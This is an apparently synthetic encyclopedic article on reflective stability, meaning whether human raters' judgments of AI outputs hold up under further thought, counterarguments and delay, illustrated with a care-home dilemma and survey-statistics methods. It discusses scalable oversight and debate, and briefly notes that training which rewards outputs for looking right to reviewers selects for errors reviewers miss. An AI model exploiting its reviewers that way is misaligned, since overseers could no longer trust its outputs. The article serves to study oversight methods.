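# Reflective stability: testing whether human judgments survive further thought, counterarguments and time

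## What it means to call an answer correct because people would endorse it on reflection

Reflective stability is the degree to which a person's judgment stays the same after longer thought, counterarguments, a delay or a rewording of the question. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people ask AI systems many questions that can't be settled by looking up, proving or measuring something. Some writers define the correct answer to such a question as the one people would accept after better thinking, and reflective stability gives a way to test whether an answer is correct in this sense. Alignment researchers also use the phrase in a different sense, to describe an AI system that would keep its own goals if it could change them.

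Suppose a woman asks an AI model whether she should move her mother into a care home. The mother is 81 and has moderate dementia. She has twice walked out of the house at night and once left the gas on. Years before the illness, she made her daughter promise never to put her in a home. The daughter works full time and sleeps badly. The model writes two answers. The "move" answer advises a care home close by, because the nights have become dangerous and the mother could not have foreseen this when she asked for the promise. The "stay" answer gives the promise considerable weight and advises six more months at home with a door alarm, a night carer and a day centre. Both answers are kind, fluent and free of factual mistakes. A rater, a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation, reads them for four minutes and gives the verdict that the move answer is better advice.

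If the daughter had asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, a program could have done the rater's job. A proof checker tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules, then accepts or rejects the whole. The result does not depend on who runs the program. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places proofs at the "crisp" end of a spectrum, where success is verifiable and experts agree on it. At the "fuzzy" end, the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since most people can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. It becomes a problem when human judgment on a fuzzy task is systematically flawed, because a person's approval is then no longer a sign that the output is right. The care-home question may well be one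 of these tasks, and the rater cannot tell from how confident they feel.

### Why the verdict matters, and why there is no answer key

Developers train AI systems on verdicts like this one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare many outputs, and developers fit a second model to predict which output a rater would prefer. They then adjust the AI system until its outputs score well on that model. The training data includes hasty verdicts as well as considered ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that if training rewards an output for looking right to reviewers, the errors that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

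The rater's job also gets harder as the systems improve. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, proposed studying it on tasks that specialists can do but that unaided laypeople and the general AI systems of the day could not. Their participants answered timed multiple-choice questions with help from a language model, which they could ask, for instance, for the best arguments for and against each choice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) says such "sandwiching" experiments usually measure the gap between what a non-expert achieves with the method and what an expert achieves. Use outside the laboratory seems to lag, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case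 of a frontier AI company running such a protocol in production.

This kind of experiment needs someone who knows the correct answers. In the care-home case, a neurologist can tell the rater how fast the disease usually progresses, and a social worker can say what a night carer costs and how often one fails to turn up. This information would improve the rater's verdict, but neither expert has special authority on how much a promise made to the woman when she was healthy should count against her safety once she is ill, or against her daughter's exhaustion. An experimenter could still score lay raters against a geriatrician's choice, but the score would measure only how closely their choices match the geriatrician's.

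In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) planned experiments on debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They wanted to use debate for questions with no other source of truth, but on those questions nobody can measure whether the judge reached the correct answer. They advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know, which leaves open what "correct" could mean for the others.

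### The answer a person would give without the limitations

Irving and Askell imagine a person who may be unable to give the right answer to a question. The person is then shown their biases in a way that helps to avoid them, given all the knowledge in the world, and allowed unlimited time to think. Alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do reliably what humans want, could then be defined as matching "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed". Irving and Askell call this endpoint reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy. A person's idealized judgment is the verdict they would reach with more knowledge, more time and fewer errors of reasoning.

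The definition addresses four reasons they give for distrusting direct answers. The first is bias. People favour their own group, and they answer quickly by rule of thumb (psychologists call this Type 1 thinking) when they should also deliberate slowly (Type 2). A rater who has just watched a relative decline in a bad care home may reject the answer recommending the move before reading it to the end.

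People may also lack the knowledge a question requires. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which requires knowledge of both medicine and law. They note that some questions span more fields than any one person knows. The care-home question requires knowledge of the course of dementia, the quality of the local homes, and the law on who may decide for someone who no longer can.

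The third reason is limited cognitive capacity, which would remain even if the rater had all the facts. "Design the best transit system" is too large a task for anyone to think through in the time available, and comparing two ways a family could spend its next five years may also be too large.

The last reason is that what counts as correct may depend on the community. In a trust game, an investor hands over money and a trustee decides how much to give back. In one community, the correct act may be to return at least half. An experimenter could learn this norm by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. Another community might give a different figure. Families and cultures differ similarly over what a daughter owes her mother. More facts and more time fix the first three defects, but the rater still would not know whose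 norms apply. Irving and Askell expect disagreement between individuals and between cultures to persist even at reflective equilibrium, and they doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. Where disagreement persists, they count a system as aligned if it recognizes what it does not know and picks an action that is acceptable however the uncertainty turns out. Advising a two-week trial stay in a home might be such an action.

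### Why "endorsed" and not simply "correct"

Irving and Askell describe where reflection ends, while Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* explains more about how it proceeds. A philosopher proposes a principle, tests it against judgments about particular cases, and revises one or the other. Intuitions carry real but limited weight, so a principle can overturn them, and the principle's simplicity and appeal also count. The rater might start with "a promise to a parent binds", consider the nights with the gas on, and conclude that the promise binds unless keeping it puts the parent in danger she never considered. Two careful people can follow this process and reach different conclusions.

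Carlsmith wants AI systems to be able and disposed to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy". Endorsing a verdict here means accepting it as one's own after looking at it again. He avoids the word "correct" because, in his view, there may be no objectively correct way to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, especially in ethics. For example, different value systems disagree about using pigs in medical experiments, and so may different ways of refining a single value system. People can still care a great deal about which way an AI system follows, because one of those ways is theirs, even if they could not describe it. Carlsmith allows that human-like philosophy may also be true in some absolute sense, but he does not rely on this.

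That caution has a drawback. If the standard rests on contingent facts about human psychology, people may endorse different conclusions however long they reflect, so anyone who calls an answer correct must specify whose endorsement they mean. Carlsmith compares the question of whose endorsement counts to the question of whom an AI system should be aligned to, and leaves it open. In the care-home case, the modest course is to speak of one rater's idealized verdict on one question and treat agreement among raters as a separate finding.

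### A benchmark built on considered preferences

At least one AI developer already scores models by a standard of this kind. In *TASTE*, an evaluation from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) assume that human judgment has to be the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. They recruited ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by a Claude model, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers were assigned to each question. Each researcher scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence about both. For each pair, a model predicts which proposal that researcher preferred. The prompt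 used for the headline results tells the model to predict the researcher's taste and set aside its own. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

TASTE defines the correct answer as the one a qualified person preferred after discussion. The 77% figure does not measure whether the same person would prefer it again, because Baig and colleagues obtained it by comparing each researcher's preference with scores from two other researchers, who had discussed the proposals separately. No researcher rated the proposals a second time without a discussion in between, and the paper does not report what share of individual verdicts changed from the first rating to the revised one. Baig and colleagues did check the models for consistency, and found that swapping the order of the two proposals moved some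 models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They did not check the researchers for consistency, although one researcher supplied about 40% of the benchmark's labels.

Agreement between people doesn't imply that each person's judgment is stable, or vice versa. Ten raters might all pick the move answer after four minutes and all switch to the stay answer after an evening's thought. They would agree perfectly both times, even though every one of them had changed their answer. TASTE documents the reverse case. Two researchers ranked three proposals differently, one valuing a simple first step and the other novelty. They heard each other out, agreed to disagree, and left their rankings essentially unchanged.

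The discussions also give some idea of what reflection might fix. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Irving and Askell's definition removes defects like these, which together account for about a third of the disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, which better knowledge might settle. But 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and it is far from clear that they would agree even with unlimited time.

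Discussion did not generally increase agreement with the outside researchers. Across all verdicts on proposals for the same question, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It rose only among strong-confidence verdicts, from 59% to 68%. Part of that gain may come from a change in which verdicts counted as strong-confidence, because the researchers in the discussions restated their confidence afterwards.

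In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) come closer to following one person's judgment over time. They rate critiques of positions in philosophy and related fields, where there is no accessible ground truth. Their main rater, Emery Cooper, rated a test set of 52 critiques and later double-checked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in discussion, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average and her double-checked ratings were 0.077 from it, so a second look had already moved her closer to the group's eventual view. The result is encouraging, but the final average includes her own ratings, which accounts for some of the closeness, and she had access to AI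 judges' verdicts while checking (she thought they added little). A distance between averages also doesn't show how many verdicts flipped. In a later post, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate that noise in the human ratings would limit even a perfect judge to about 85 points out of 100 on an expanded version of the dataset. That estimate is also based on agreement between raters.

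### A verdict nobody can observe

Seven hours of discussion falls far short of unlimited time and all the knowledge in the world. No experimenter will ever observe a rater's idealized verdict, so the claim "on reflection this rater would endorse the move answer" yields no prediction as it stands. Someone who believes the claim and someone who denies it can both take the same four-minute choice as confirmation. Asking the rater "would you still think so on reflection?" does not help much, because the reply is another unreflective judgment.

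The claim therefore needs observable consequences, and experimenters can look for them by prompting a little of the reflection the definition describes. They can give the rater an evening instead of four minutes, show them the best case for the stay answer, ask again after a fortnight, or ask which answer is *worse* advice. Each is a probe, a controlled challenge to the verdict. The way the experimenter puts the question may itself influence the rater. Carlsmith describes cases where a person would give opposite answers depending on how a situation was explained. With that reservation, if the rater would endorse the move answer on reflection, their verdict should usually survive such probes. If the probes regularly change it, the four-minute verdict was a poor guide to the idealized one.

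## Stating the claim so that it can fail, and scoring the result

A testable claim about what people would endorse on reflection must specify whose verdict it covers, on which question, under which probes, for how long, and how much revision would count against it. For the care-home case, an experimenter might write down the following plan before collecting any data.

Eight hundred adults who have helped look after a parent with dementia will read both answers for four minutes and choose the better advice for this daughter. Two days later, half of them, picked at random, will read a 600-word case against their choice, written by an experienced social worker, think for twenty minutes and choose again. The other half will read 600 words on an unrelated subject, wait twenty minutes and choose again. The claim is that four-minute verdicts on this question are stable, and it fails if the opposing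 case changes the minds of more than 10% of the raters who read it.

The care-home plan needs hundreds of raters because one rater answering one question either switches or doesn't, which gives no rate. With hundreds, it shows how well quick verdicts on one question hold up among people of one kind. Putting several hundred questions to one rater would instead show how far to trust that rater's quick verdicts in general.

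The wording of the question also needs care. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each could consistently answer a question the experimenter did not ask, and repeating the question would not reveal this. Questions that combine two ideas, such as "Which answer is kinder and more practical?", cause a different problem. The US Census Bureau asked American school staff the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, including whether the school had a "drug, alcohol, and/or tobacco use" prevention programme. Bushery, Schreiner and Sebron, in *Response Variance in the 1993-94 Schools and Staffing Survey*, suspected that schools with a programme for only some of the three might wrongly answer no.

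Fixing the probe and the time prevents the claim's defenders from dismissing a bad result by saying that real reflection takes a year. It also limits what they can claim from a good result, which shows only that the verdict survived twenty minutes and one social worker. The 10% threshold is a judgment call, but the experimenter has to set it in advance. Otherwise someone could call a result of 15% "mostly stable" after seeing it.

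### Separating changed minds from noise

The revision rate, R, is the share of verdicts that differ before and after the probe. Survey statisticians call this the gross difference rate. Suppose 400 raters read the case against their choice and 80 of them switch. R is then 20%.

Some of them would have switched anyway, because people misread, click carelessly, or find the choice so close that a different mood tips it. The placebo revision rate, R0, is the revision rate among raters who choose again without any new reason to change, here those who read the unrelated text. Participants in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) also had no new reason to change. In ten sessions over two weeks, they said which patient should receive a kidney, while the researchers varied only the order of presentation. If 40 of the 400 placebo raters switch, R0 is 10%.

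The excess revision, R − R0, is 10 percentage points, which equals the experimenter's threshold. But subtraction undercounts changed minds because noise hides some of them. For example, a rater who has changed their mind in favor of the stay answer may still click the move answer by mistake.

To correct for this, let q be the share of raters whose minds the probe really changed, and suppose noise reverses any verdict with probability R0. Raters who did not change their minds, a share 1 − q, appear to switch with probability R0. Raters who did change their minds appear to switch unless noise reverses them back, so with probability 1 − R0. Adding the two groups gives

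R = (1 − q)R0 + q(1 − R0) = R0 + q(1 − 2R0)

and therefore

q = (R − R0) / (1 − 2R0).

With R0 at 10% and R at 20%, q is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. To check this, suppose 50 of the 400 raters changed their minds. Of those, 45 would be counted as switching, and noise would add 35 of the other 350, for a total of 80, or 20% of 400. The estimate is now above the 10% line, but with 400 raters in each group the margin of error is about six points.

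Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the general version, which has separate error rates for people with and without the disease. Setting both error rates to R0 gives the formula above. The estimator fails when the test is as likely to be positive for healthy people as for sick people, which here means R0 = 50%. A second verdict then carries no information about the first, and the formula's denominator, 1 − 2R0, is zero.

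The problem begins well before that point. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI responses, then compared them again three days later. When they had first rated one response only slightly better, they preferred the same one again 58.6% of the time, which makes R0 about 41%. At that R0, each percentage point of error in R becomes nearly six in q.

### When the assumptions fail

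The simple formula assumes that noise is as likely to change a "move" verdict to "stay" as the reverse. Suppose instead that in the placebo group 5% of the raters who began with "move" switch, and 15% of those who began with "stay" do. If the groups are equally large, R0 is still 10%. Now suppose that 20% of the raters who began with "move" switch after reading the case against it. The simple formula gives 12.5% again. But only 5% of these raters would have switched through noise, and noise returns 15% of those who were really persuaded to a "move" answer. The general formula gives (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.15), or about 19%.

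Some evidence suggests that real rating data is lopsided in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed people's scores, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various prompts were. Raters with below-average inconsistency gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans toward permissive judgments and is not symmetric noise. However, they compared different people, not one person's first and second answers. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the gap.

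The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the raters whose minds change are no noisier than the others. Suppose half the raters are sure of their verdict and never switch, while the other half find the question close. Of that second half, 40% switch under the placebo, and the counterargument truly changes the minds of 50%. Overall, R0 is 20% and R is 25%, so the formula puts q at about 8%, when it is really 25%. Calculating q separately for each half gives the right answer. An experimenter should therefore ask raters how confident they are when they first choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one response *much* better stuck with it 73.9% of the time, well above the figure for slight preferences.

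Memory can also distort the result. Bushery and colleagues note that people who remember their first answer and repeat it make a question look more reliable than it is. This makes the comparison between the groups unfair if memory affects one more than the other, which may happen because a counterargument gives raters a reason to think again and an unrelated text doesn't. Suppose raters who judge the question afresh contradict themselves 20% of the time. The placebo raters mostly repeat what they remember, so R0 is 10%. The other raters reconsider the question and find the counterargument unconvincing, but still switch 20% of the time through noise alone. The formula then gives 12.5% as the share of raters who changed their minds, although the true share is zero.

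Finally, some placebo raters really change their minds, perhaps after talking to a sister during the two days. Subtracting R0 is still the right way to isolate the effect of the counterargument, but R0 also needs to be reported separately, because a verdict that drifts without any argument is hardly stable. Researchers cannot tell from the numbers alone why verdicts drift. Almost half the questions that Bushery and colleagues checked with school administrators had high response variance, meaning that more of the variation in answers came from response error than from differences between respondents. Nearly all of these questions asked for opinions or perceptions, and the re-interviews could not distinguish changed opinions from badly designed questions. The distinction matters in practice, since *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that different causes of changing preferences call for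 different approaches to alignment.

A low R0 can also mislead. If every rater answered at random, choosing "move" with 95% probability, only 9.5% would contradict themselves on a second asking, so an R0 of 10% would be no better than chance. With an even split, chance would produce an R0 of 50%. Survey statisticians allow for this with the index of inconsistency, the ratio of response variance to total variance. For a two-way choice it equals R0 / (2p(1 − p)), where p is the share choosing "move". An R0 of 10% gives an index of 20% when raters split evenly, and over 100% when 95% of them choose "move". Bushery and colleagues treat values below 20% as low and above 50% as high. According to *Simple Response Variance Then and Now*, survey organizations around the world have relied on these methods for more than 40 years.

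### Which way the raters switch

R counts a switch from "move" to "stay" the same as one from "stay" to "move", but the two affect the claim differently. Suppose that of the 400 raters who read a counterargument, 240 began with "move" and 160 with "stay". If 40 switch each way, "move" still has 240 supporters. If 72 leave "move" and only 8 join it, its support falls to 176. R is 20% in both cases, but the net movement is zero in the first and 16 percentage points in the second. Survey researchers call this net movement the net difference rate. The U.S. Census Bureau (2023) used both measures to test reworded income questions, treating the gross rate as a sign of reliability and the net rate as a sign of bias.

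If equal numbers of raters switch in each direction, that suggests uncertainty. The raters may have found the choice close, or they may have had no opinion and answered because someone asked. Survey researchers call the second case a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes but keep weakly held preferences as partial evidence. One group may also hold its judgment more firmly than the other even when equal numbers switch. In the example, 40 raters switched in each direction, which is 17% of those who began with "move" and 25% of those who began with "stay".

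When nearly everyone switches the same way, either the first verdicts shared a bias that the probe corrected, or the probe introduced one. Perhaps four minutes was enough to notice the gas but not to take in the promise, or perhaps the social worker wrote better in defence of "stay". The count of switches fits both explanations. An experimenter can commission several writers to argue each side. If "stay" gains support regardless of the writer, a biased first verdict becomes more likely, though "stay" might just be the easier side to argue well. The placebo group offers a separate check, because if raters are asked again under the same conditions, net movement should be close to zero. Drift in one direction suggests that something other than the counterargument is influencing them.

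### Settling, and agreement between routes

A single probe doesn't show whether judgments converge with further reflection. If there is an idealized verdict to approach, raters who go through several rounds of probes should change less and less. Judgments are settling if later rounds produce less excess revision than earlier ones, where excess revision is the amount above that round's placebo rate. Excess revision of 16, 8 and 4 points over three rounds is settling, but 16, 15 and 17 is not. If the halving continued, all the later rounds together would add at most another 4 points. Revision can also shrink every round while its running total grows without limit, as it would if it were 16 points divided by the round number (16, 8, 5.3, 4 and so on).

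Each round should be compared with the one before it. A rater who goes from "move" to "stay" and back has revised twice, but comparing only the first and last verdicts would miss both changes. Revisions can also become less frequent for reasons other than judgments settling. Raters get tired or feel they ought to stick to their last answer, and if the strongest argument comes first, later ones will change fewer verdicts. Giving the probes in random order removes the last problem but not the others.

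Raters' final verdicts can also depend on the order in which they read the arguments, which is called path dependence. Suppose one group reads about the failure rate of night carers and then the case for keeping the promise, while another reads the same two texts in reverse. If 60% of the first group and 59% of the second end up choosing "move", the two orders lead to nearly the same result. If the figures are 70% and 45%, the verdict depends on the order, and "what they would conclude on reflection" has no single answer for this question. No rater can read the texts fresh in both orders, so the comparison has to be between randomly chosen groups. Comparing two groups that read the texts in the *same* order shows how large a gap chance produces. The last probe should vary as well, since sequences that all end with the same powerful argument may lead to the same verdict only because of that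 argument.

The debate method proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* depends on similar agreement. In its example, the debaters argue over whether someone should go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. They might argue about a passport that won't arrive in time or about the heat, but the judge hears only one of these lines of argument. If both debaters are good at predicting which lines would win, the one they choose is evidence that the others would have led to the same result. In a reflective stability test, nobody with that skill picks the order of the probes, so the experimenter has to try several orders and compare the final judgments.

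### When a rater finds both answers acceptable

All these measures assume that each rater holds one verdict at a time. But a rater may think that the move answer and the stay answer are each reasonable, depending on how much weight one gives the promise. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls it rating indeterminacy when a rater may consider more than one rating correct. Most rating tasks allow only one rating, a format known as forced choice.

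Forced choice can produce instability where no opinion has changed. In one illustration, Guerdan and colleagues suppose that 30% of raters find both options reasonable and pick either with equal probability when they have to choose. If the same is true of the care-home question, and the other 70% give the same answer both times, half of that 30% will pick differently on a second asking, so R0 is 15%.

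The scoring gets worse when a counterargument pushes raters slightly toward one answer. Suppose a weak counterargument leads all the undecided raters to choose "stay". Half of them had already picked "stay", so 15% of all raters switch. R equals R0, so excess revision is zero and the formula shows no effect, even though support for "move" has dropped by 15 points. Only the direction of the switches reveals the shift, and even that doesn't show that the raters still consider both answers reasonable.

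Forced-choice data can't show how many raters would accept either option. A result of 60% for "move" and 40% for "stay" might come entirely from firm opinions, or from 45% firm on "move", 25% firm on "stay" and 30% who would accept either and whose answers split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover what raters find acceptable from their forced choices only if the task tells them what to do when more than one option seems right. Adding a "tie" option with a clear instruction to use it in that case is enough. Otherwise they recommend a response set, in which the rater ticks every option that could reasonably apply.

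Guerdan and colleagues tested the difference by choosing AI models to stand in for human raters. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, models chosen by the usual forced-choice comparison performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. In a preprint with eight models, the best one for rating toxicity came second to last under forced choice. But the datasets contained no response sets from humans, so the 31% is a worst case that depends on assumptions about human raters. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who reject an option under forced choice would still tick it in a response set, and they tried a range of values based on the models' own behaviour. At rates up to roughly 20–30%, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as their response-set measure.

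Response sets are useful in a stability test mainly because they separate kinds of revision. A rater who first ticks only "move" and then, after the counterargument, ticks both "move" and "stay" has widened their view, while one who switches to only "stay" has reversed it. Forced choice might record both changes as the same switch, or miss the widening. Response sets take raters more effort and so cost more, but an experimenter doesn't need them for every item. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting both formats on 100 items and using these to correct the remaining forced choices worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

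## Asking the same question again after a delay

An experimenter should begin by asking raters the same question twice, with nothing new to consider in between, because this measures the placebo revision rate needed to interpret every other probe. If verdicts on a question change about as often as guesses would, raters have no settled judgment for a counterargument to overturn, and the experimenter can rewrite or drop the question before paying a social worker to argue about it. The delay between the two askings should match the delay in the probe it is compared with, since a revision rate measured over two weeks is the wrong baseline for a counterargument that raters respond to after twenty minutes.

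### How long to wait

Raters who are asked again too soon can repeat an answer they remember instead of judging again. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) reviews experiments on how often people can reproduce their earlier survey answers. In one, about 70% succeeded after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. In another, 61% succeeded after about 20 minutes.

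Some people reproduce their earlier answer without remembering it, because they still hold the same opinion or guess right. Researchers therefore also ask people whether they remember their answer. Suppose 60% of those who say yes reproduce it correctly, compared with 35% of those who say no. The 35% approximates how often people reproduce their answer through stable opinions and luck alone, and the 25-point gap approximates the effect of memory. The gap may overstate that effect, though, because people with firm opinions may be more inclined to say they remember, and they would have given the same answer anyway.

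Rettig and Struminskaya made this comparison in a German panel survey after four months. Some respondents still remembered their answers, but far fewer than in experiments within a single survey, and they conclude that memory poses little risk from about four months on. But someone who judged the care-home question in March may have moved a parent into a home by July, and their new verdict would reflect that experience rather than noise. Shorter waits may be good enough. In one study that Rettig and Struminskaya cite, encouraging people to repeat their earlier answer, or discouraging them from using it, made almost no difference to consistency after 17 to 25 days. For the care-home question, about three weeks seems a reasonable compromise.

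Two-way choices need more caution than these figures suggest, since "move" is easier to remember than 7 out of 10. *Memory Effects* (Rettig, Blom and Höhne, 2023) mentions a study in which 88% of people reproduced their answer within one survey, and suggests that its short five-point scale may explain the high figure. In the paper's own experiment, people who chose an extreme answer were more likely to reproduce it twenty minutes later. If the same is true of raters, memory helps make their most emphatic verdicts look stable, and those are the verdicts an experimenter would be most inclined to trust.

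### Disguising the repeats

Raters who notice a repeated question may try to look consistent, or may change their answer because they assume the experimenter wants a different one, which is called a demand effect. Researchers usually address both problems by changing details that should not affect the answer. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people about the same moral dilemmas a week apart, and gave the characters new names matched for gender, ethnicity and length.

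When raters judge a pair of AI responses a second time, an experimenter can swap the order of the responses. This exposes raters who always pick the left-hand response and would otherwise look consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay, and all the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals on a five-point scale. That is encouraging, though one point is a quarter of the scale's range. If a judgment does change after a swap, either the new order or the passage of time may be responsible, so it is better to swap a random half of the repeats and compare them with the other half.

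The care-home case is hard to disguise because people remember stories better than tables of figures. An experimenter could rename the family, reorder the details and place the case among other family dilemmas. Replacing the gas left on with lost keys would change the case too much, because the house would seem safer.

For routine rating work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and 15–20 repeats per rater. That many repeats is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to rank careful raters, because a rater who contradicts themselves 15% of the time in the long run could easily show any rate from 0% to 30% on 20 repeats. By their estimate, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 rating budget.

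Repeating a question both within a session and between sessions helps to separate noise from real change. People seldom change their minds within 15 minutes without a reason, so contradictions within a session are mostly noise. If raters contradict themselves 10% of the time both within and between sessions, their opinions have probably not changed. If the rate is 10% within sessions and 18% between them, something has changed, but not necessarily their opinions, because a bad mood can last a whole session and be gone by the next. Raters also remember their answers better within a session, which makes the within-session rate too low as a measure of noise.

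### Six kidney choices, asked again and again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues combined most of these precautions. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependants and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about 45 hours apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled each time. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the hardest two, four features favoured each patient.

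Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers only the 404 of those who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. People who come back for a third session of kidney comparisons are probably more conscientious than those who don't, so the rates may be lower than they would be among raters in general.

For each participant and each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues calculated

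response stability = (times the participant chose their more frequent answer) / (times they saw the comparison).

Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose Patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8 and a response instability of 0.2, or 20%. (The text introducing the formula mistakenly describes response stability as the fraction of answers that deviate from the usual one, which is the instability.) Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% depending on the comparison, and it was lowest on the two easy ones.

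A revision rate compares one answer with another, so these percentages need to be converted. Let m be the share of a participant's answers that are in the minority, so m is 0.2 in the example. Two answers picked at random disagree if exactly one is a minority answer, which has probability 2m(1 − m) because either can come first. An instability of 6% therefore corresponds to a revision rate of about 11%, and an instability of 20% to one of 32%. If participants differ in m, the average revision rate is lower than the formula gives for their average instability. For example, if half of them always give the same answer and the other half give the minority answer 40% of the time, average instability is still 20%, but pairs of answers disagree only 24% of the time.

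Response stability also makes guessers look more consistent than they are. In six coin tosses, the more frequent side comes up about 66% of the time on average, because most sets of six tosses split unevenly. Participants who guessed six times would therefore show an instability of about 34% rather than 50%. Compared with 34%, the 20% instability on the harder comparisons is high. The measure also pools all of a participant's answers, so it does not separate contradictions within a session from those between sessions.

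The second measure, model stability, compares the rules behind a participant's answers in two sessions. For each participant, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the choices from each session to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each feature. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices for the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions above the level expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement above that level. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. It would fall if a participant first favoured patients who had waited longest and later favoured those with children, even if none of the six repeated choices changed.

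Model stability declined as the time between sessions grew, which pure noise would not produce, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Participants with unstable responses also tended to have unstable models (a correlation of 0.65). Some of that is expected, because a model fitted to 60 erratic choices will vary from session to session even if the participant's values stay the same.

### Changed minds or noise

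Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow a person's preferences when they change through reflection or a new value, and ignore changes due to fatigue or wandering attention. They argue that the instability they found is more than random noise, because it was higher when participants found a comparison hard, considered more features or thought for longer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because a comparison was hard, by their measure, when the two patients came out nearly equal for that participant, which is when a small random fluctuation would reverse the choice.

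To look for different kinds of change, the researchers divided participants at the median of each measure. They counted 147 participants as stable on both measures, 153 as unstable on both and 104 as stable on only one. The distinction matters for training because AI models fitted to individual participants had an error rate 16 percentage points higher when predicting the choices of those unstable on both measures than of those stable on both.

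Participants with stable responses tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and looked only for the feature they cared about most. The doubly unstable participants kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. They may not have formed a view yet, or may have been treating each case on its merits. The same choices fit either explanation, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to know people's reasons. A rater who answers "move" twice and then "stay" twice over four weeks may have come to take the promise more seriously, or may have stopped reading after the first paragraph.

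Asking people why their answers changed helps explain the changes, but perhaps not much. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people rate six moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. In each dilemma, sacrificing one person would save several others, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car. The participants rated the dilemmas again 6–8 days later, and 241 of them did so a third time after another week. Between the first two rounds, 49% of ratings changed, but only 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or back. Between the second and third rounds, 12% crossed it. Only about 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma through thought or discussion, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds.

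The third round was a better test of whether people had good reasons for reversing their judgments. If they had, the new judgments should generally have lasted. Instead, the odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times higher where the participant had already reversed between the first and second, and a second reversal returned them to their original side. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest measurement error or passing influences such as tiredness as possible causes, but they tested for neither.

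The same idea applies to the care-home question. If a rater's answers vary only through noise, the order of those answers is arbitrary, so about half of the raters who switch at the second asking should switch back at the third. If raters have changed their minds lastingly, switching back should be about as rare as any other slip. The rate of switching back therefore shows whether many raters changed their minds, but not which ones.

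### Answers with no opinion behind them

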